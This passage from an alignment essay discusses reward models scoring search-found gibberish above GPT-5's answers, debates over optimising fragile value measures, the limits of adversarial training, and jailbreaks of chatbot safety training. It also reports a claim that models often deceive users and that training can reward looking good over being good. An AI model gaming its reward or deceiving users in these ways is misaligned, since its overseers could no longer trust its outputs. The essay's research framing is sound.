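| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
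| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Found by search, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Found by search, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 answers to the Llama-based model's prompts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The search produced a mix of strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and fragments of several languages, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the formula used in training, this difference corresponds to predicted odds of about 500,000 to 1 that people would prefer the gibberish.

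Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model does not overrate everything unfamiliar. Shuffled answers also scored badly, averaging −18.15 before training. The high scores come from rare patterns that a search can find but random sampling would almost never produce, much like the unrecognizable pictures that image classifiers label with confidence.

The alien-concept reading requires the patterns to predict good answers in ordinary text, which these experiments do not test. One result makes that reading less likely. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut short the answers found with the other model's vocabulary, the average score stayed at about 7 or below until 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. Many weak signs of quality would probably have raised the score more steadily. But the search scored only complete answers during training, so training did not favor patterns that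 also work when shortened.

The results fit both of the other readings. Training comparisons contain almost no gibberish, so they hardly constrain its score, and a defender of the artifact reading could say that the gibberish reveals little about how the model judges real answers. But the problem persisted when the search changed, as the wrong-concept reading predicts. Two scrambling rules produced different gibberish with high scores, and Bukharin and colleagues' search produced readable bad answers that other reward models scored highly. It is also more reasonable to expect a measure of good answers to reject gibberish than to expect a classifier to reject static, because the measure can always give a low score, while a classifier may have no "none of these" option.

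The best evidence for the alien-concept reading comes from more familiar flaws in reward models. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward models favored overly long or flattering answers, and note that such answers can seem better even to a careful reader. People can recognize length and flattery, so these cues are alien only in the sense that people wouldn't accept them as reasons to prefer an answer. A reward model that has learned them may be predicting the raters' choices correctly.

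All of these searches follow a path that could affect what they find. An exhaustive search avoids this problem. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt, so the highest-scoring token is a true maximum among answers of that length. The method quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers.

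### The dispute over whether maxima matter

According to an older argument about AI risk, human values are fragile, so a system that learned all but one part of them could produce a worthless future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared values with faces. A picture of a face without a nose is also badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs do not leave out noses. If networks can learn something as complicated as a face from examples, they might learn values the same way.

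Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not accept the comparison until the "maximally-facelike image looks human". He agreed that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask for the most face-like thing possible, the result is not very human. Other participants in the online discussion replied that this misdescribes generators, which draw samples from the distribution of faces they have learned rather than maximizing a face score. One of them posted an ordinary face that the generator StyleGAN2-ADA produces from the single most probable setting of its inputs.

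The counter-reply was that sampling is the wrong comparison, because we want a measure of value to select among options. Someone trying to write an excellent essay needs to recognize excellence and has little use for the most typical essay. A measure used for selection has to stay accurate on whatever scores highest, which is much harder than producing typical examples. The counter-reply is right about this, as the example with padded answers shows. The reward model there was useful for comparing two random answers but failed badly at choosing among 10,000.

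Defenders of the comparison also argued that a system could plan by sampling. It would combine a model of realistic plans with a measure of how good each plan is, as image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a text prompt. An objector replied that staying close to realistic plans gives up quality for typicality. Sampling works for faces because the training pictures are full of faces, but the best futures might look nothing like the past. The objector predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when a classifier steered it toward them.

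A comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point with a video game. Suppose pressing buttons at random has less than one chance in $10^{100}$ of beating the first opponent, and a model learns from a million random games. Asking the model for a game in which the player wins is formally a request for a sample, but the data contain no wins, so the model has to extrapolate as far as a maximizer would. Sampling therefore avoids the problem only when good outcomes are reasonably common in the data.

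Alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned whether an agent would look for such maxima at all. Turner argues that an agent's values lead it to change the world, not to activate those values more strongly. In Turner's example, someone who wants a good relationship does not search for the partner who would most strongly activate their concept of a good relationship. If they thought of a plan to do so, the part of them that wants one might favor it, but they would not go looking for such a plan or want to find it.

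This is a reasonable account of people, and it removes one route to strange maxima. But it covers only an agent's own planning, not searches that developers run. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not a high score is one of the language model's own goals. How far it pushes depends on the training run. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, even training on the score for too long produced answers that people judged worse only about a fifth of the time, and in a related test many of the language model's answers had only small quirks such as excessive formatting. Zhang, Huo and colleagues reached gibberish in every case with a standard algorithm and learning rate, but they scrambled the text and removed the penalty. So the starting point of a search and how far it may go matter for reward models, as they do for pictures.

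### Predictions about robust learning

How well it works to retrain a model on the flaws a search has found depends on how many flaws the model has. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes opposing predictions about this made in 2018 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but that the network does not label as people intended. He thought that a powerful intelligence could find these inputs and that more computing power would not remove them. He predicted that no competitive form of supervised learning would be free of them by the time developers were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning. He would still have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow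 a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it.

Christiano thought that classifying every perturbed picture correctly most likely just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

In 2024, Davis thought Christiano's side looked somewhat better, though he said he was not an expert and that it might be too early to tell. Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks also change what people see led him to this judgment. On this view, non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explain most adversarial examples, and better methods, perhaps with more computation, can deal with them. Adversarial examples would then be no reason to give up on building AI with neural networks.

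Later results are less encouraging. The robust networks that researchers tested in 2026 still failed on many invisibly altered photographs and often disagreed with people. Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far for image classifiers, but these results don't refute Christiano's, which is about what would happen with enough capacity and data and doesn't specify how much is enough.

### Attacks without limits and labels without authority

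Adversarial training also needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. Both are easy to supply for pictures, because the rule is that a change within the perturbation budget never alters the label.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected in a comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial training for values lacks both a limit on what the attacker can do and a distance within which two situations are guaranteed to be equally good. If the "attacker" is a very capable AI system trying to make the world score as highly as possible, we have to assume that it may do anything. Even a small change to a situation, such as whether someone consented, can matter a great deal. People could label the new situations directly, but this is slow and expensive, and human judgment may have adversarial examples of its own. Dai suspects that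 adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features. He thinks a real solution may require understanding how philosophical reasoning works well enough to extend human values correctly to unfamiliar cases.

Bukharin and colleagues found practical substitutes for both missing ingredients. Their attack stayed within a language model's ordinary range of writing, and strong disagreement between two reward models replaced the human label. Neither substitute answers Dai's argument. A more capable system could search outside that range, where the scrambled answers lie, and the substitute label will be wrong whenever the second reward model shares the first one's mistake. Even for the two Nemotron models, in about one case out of five, people did not confirm that the answer was worse.

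Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez identified a related weakness in the comparison between values and faces while discussing Grace's essay. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a good picture of a face, but they are much worse at recognizing good outcomes. Fernandez's example is keeping a diamond safe in a room, where a thief could make everything look right after the diamond is gone. Erdil argued that training on human ratings would teach a system to produce things that look good, which can be very different from things that are good.

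All three readings use human judgment as the correct standard for the network's concept, but that judgment can be wrong. If raters approve of a confident wrong answer, a reward model that scores it highly has accurately learned what they approve of. More labels from the same raters would reinforce the mistake. Correcting it would require labels from people with more time, more expertise or some means of checking the facts.

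Erdil added that how much an error matters depends on the use. A face generator that fails once in a million tries does almost no harm, and the failure provides a useful training example. The same failure rate could be unacceptable for a system that makes decisions if a single one can cause a disaster. High average accuracy doesn't limit the damage from rare errors, and searching for high scores makes those errors common. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but for other reasons.

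Stanislav Fort, who later coauthored the work on Direct Ascent Synthesis, argued in 2024 that vision is a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, we try to teach a machine a function that people can apply but cannot write down. The machine agrees with us on nearly every example we check. Its mistakes are too rare for random testing to find, but numerous enough that a deliberate search finds them easily. Fort regards adversarial training as patching these mistakes one at a time, and compares it to safety training for chatbots that users keep finding ways around. He thinks researchers have to solve vision on the way to aligning more general systems, because it has established tests and a much narrower task. He quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who told an audience of AI safety researchers in 2024 that his own field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and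 "got nowhere", and that their problem was harder.

If researchers cannot make a classifier agree with people about dogs, where anyone can supply the right answer, we should not expect the same methods to work for values. Success with dogs would be weaker evidence about values, because it would rely on labels that people give easily and correctly, and Dai and Fernandez argue that values lack such labels. Alignment may also require less than Fort asks. One participant in the Soares exchange doubted that it requires a measure that holds up against an arbitrarily capable adversary, and a system that never searches very hard would not need one.

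### Having the concept and acting on it

A system could have an accurate concept of human values and not act on it. A con artist, for example, may understand very well what the victim cares about. Several people discussing Grace's essay said this had always been their main worry. They thought a very capable AI system would learn what people value just as it learns chemistry, without caring about it.

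Others replied that the accuracy of the concept still matters because developers have to shape a system's goals while it is still weak, using whatever measure of value they have then. If that measure is a flawed reward model, a better understanding later will not automatically replace the goals the system already has. The three readings concern the quality of the measure, but even a perfect measure would not determine which goals the system learns. A language model that learns to write high-scoring answers could have the goal of helping or the goal of scoring well, and its answers would look the same in either case wherever the score was accurate.

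*Dialogue*, a discussion published in 2026, shows that researchers disagree widely even on the first half of the problem. The AI safety researcher davidad holds that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models came to understand what it means to be good, rather than just imitating human opinions. davidad argues that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, but agrees that the models often deceive their users and do not reliably act on what they have understood. A student who understands calculus can also make mistakes in an exam, though different ones from a student who does not.

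The other speaker denies that people or language models have found any such concept. Models give contradictory answers about good policies depending on how someone phrases the question, which is hard to explain if a single coherent idea underlies the answers. davidad's evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models, and he thinks question-and-answer tests cannot measure the concept. The other speaker replies that people who spend that long with a model gradually adapt to it and lose the detachment they need to judge it.
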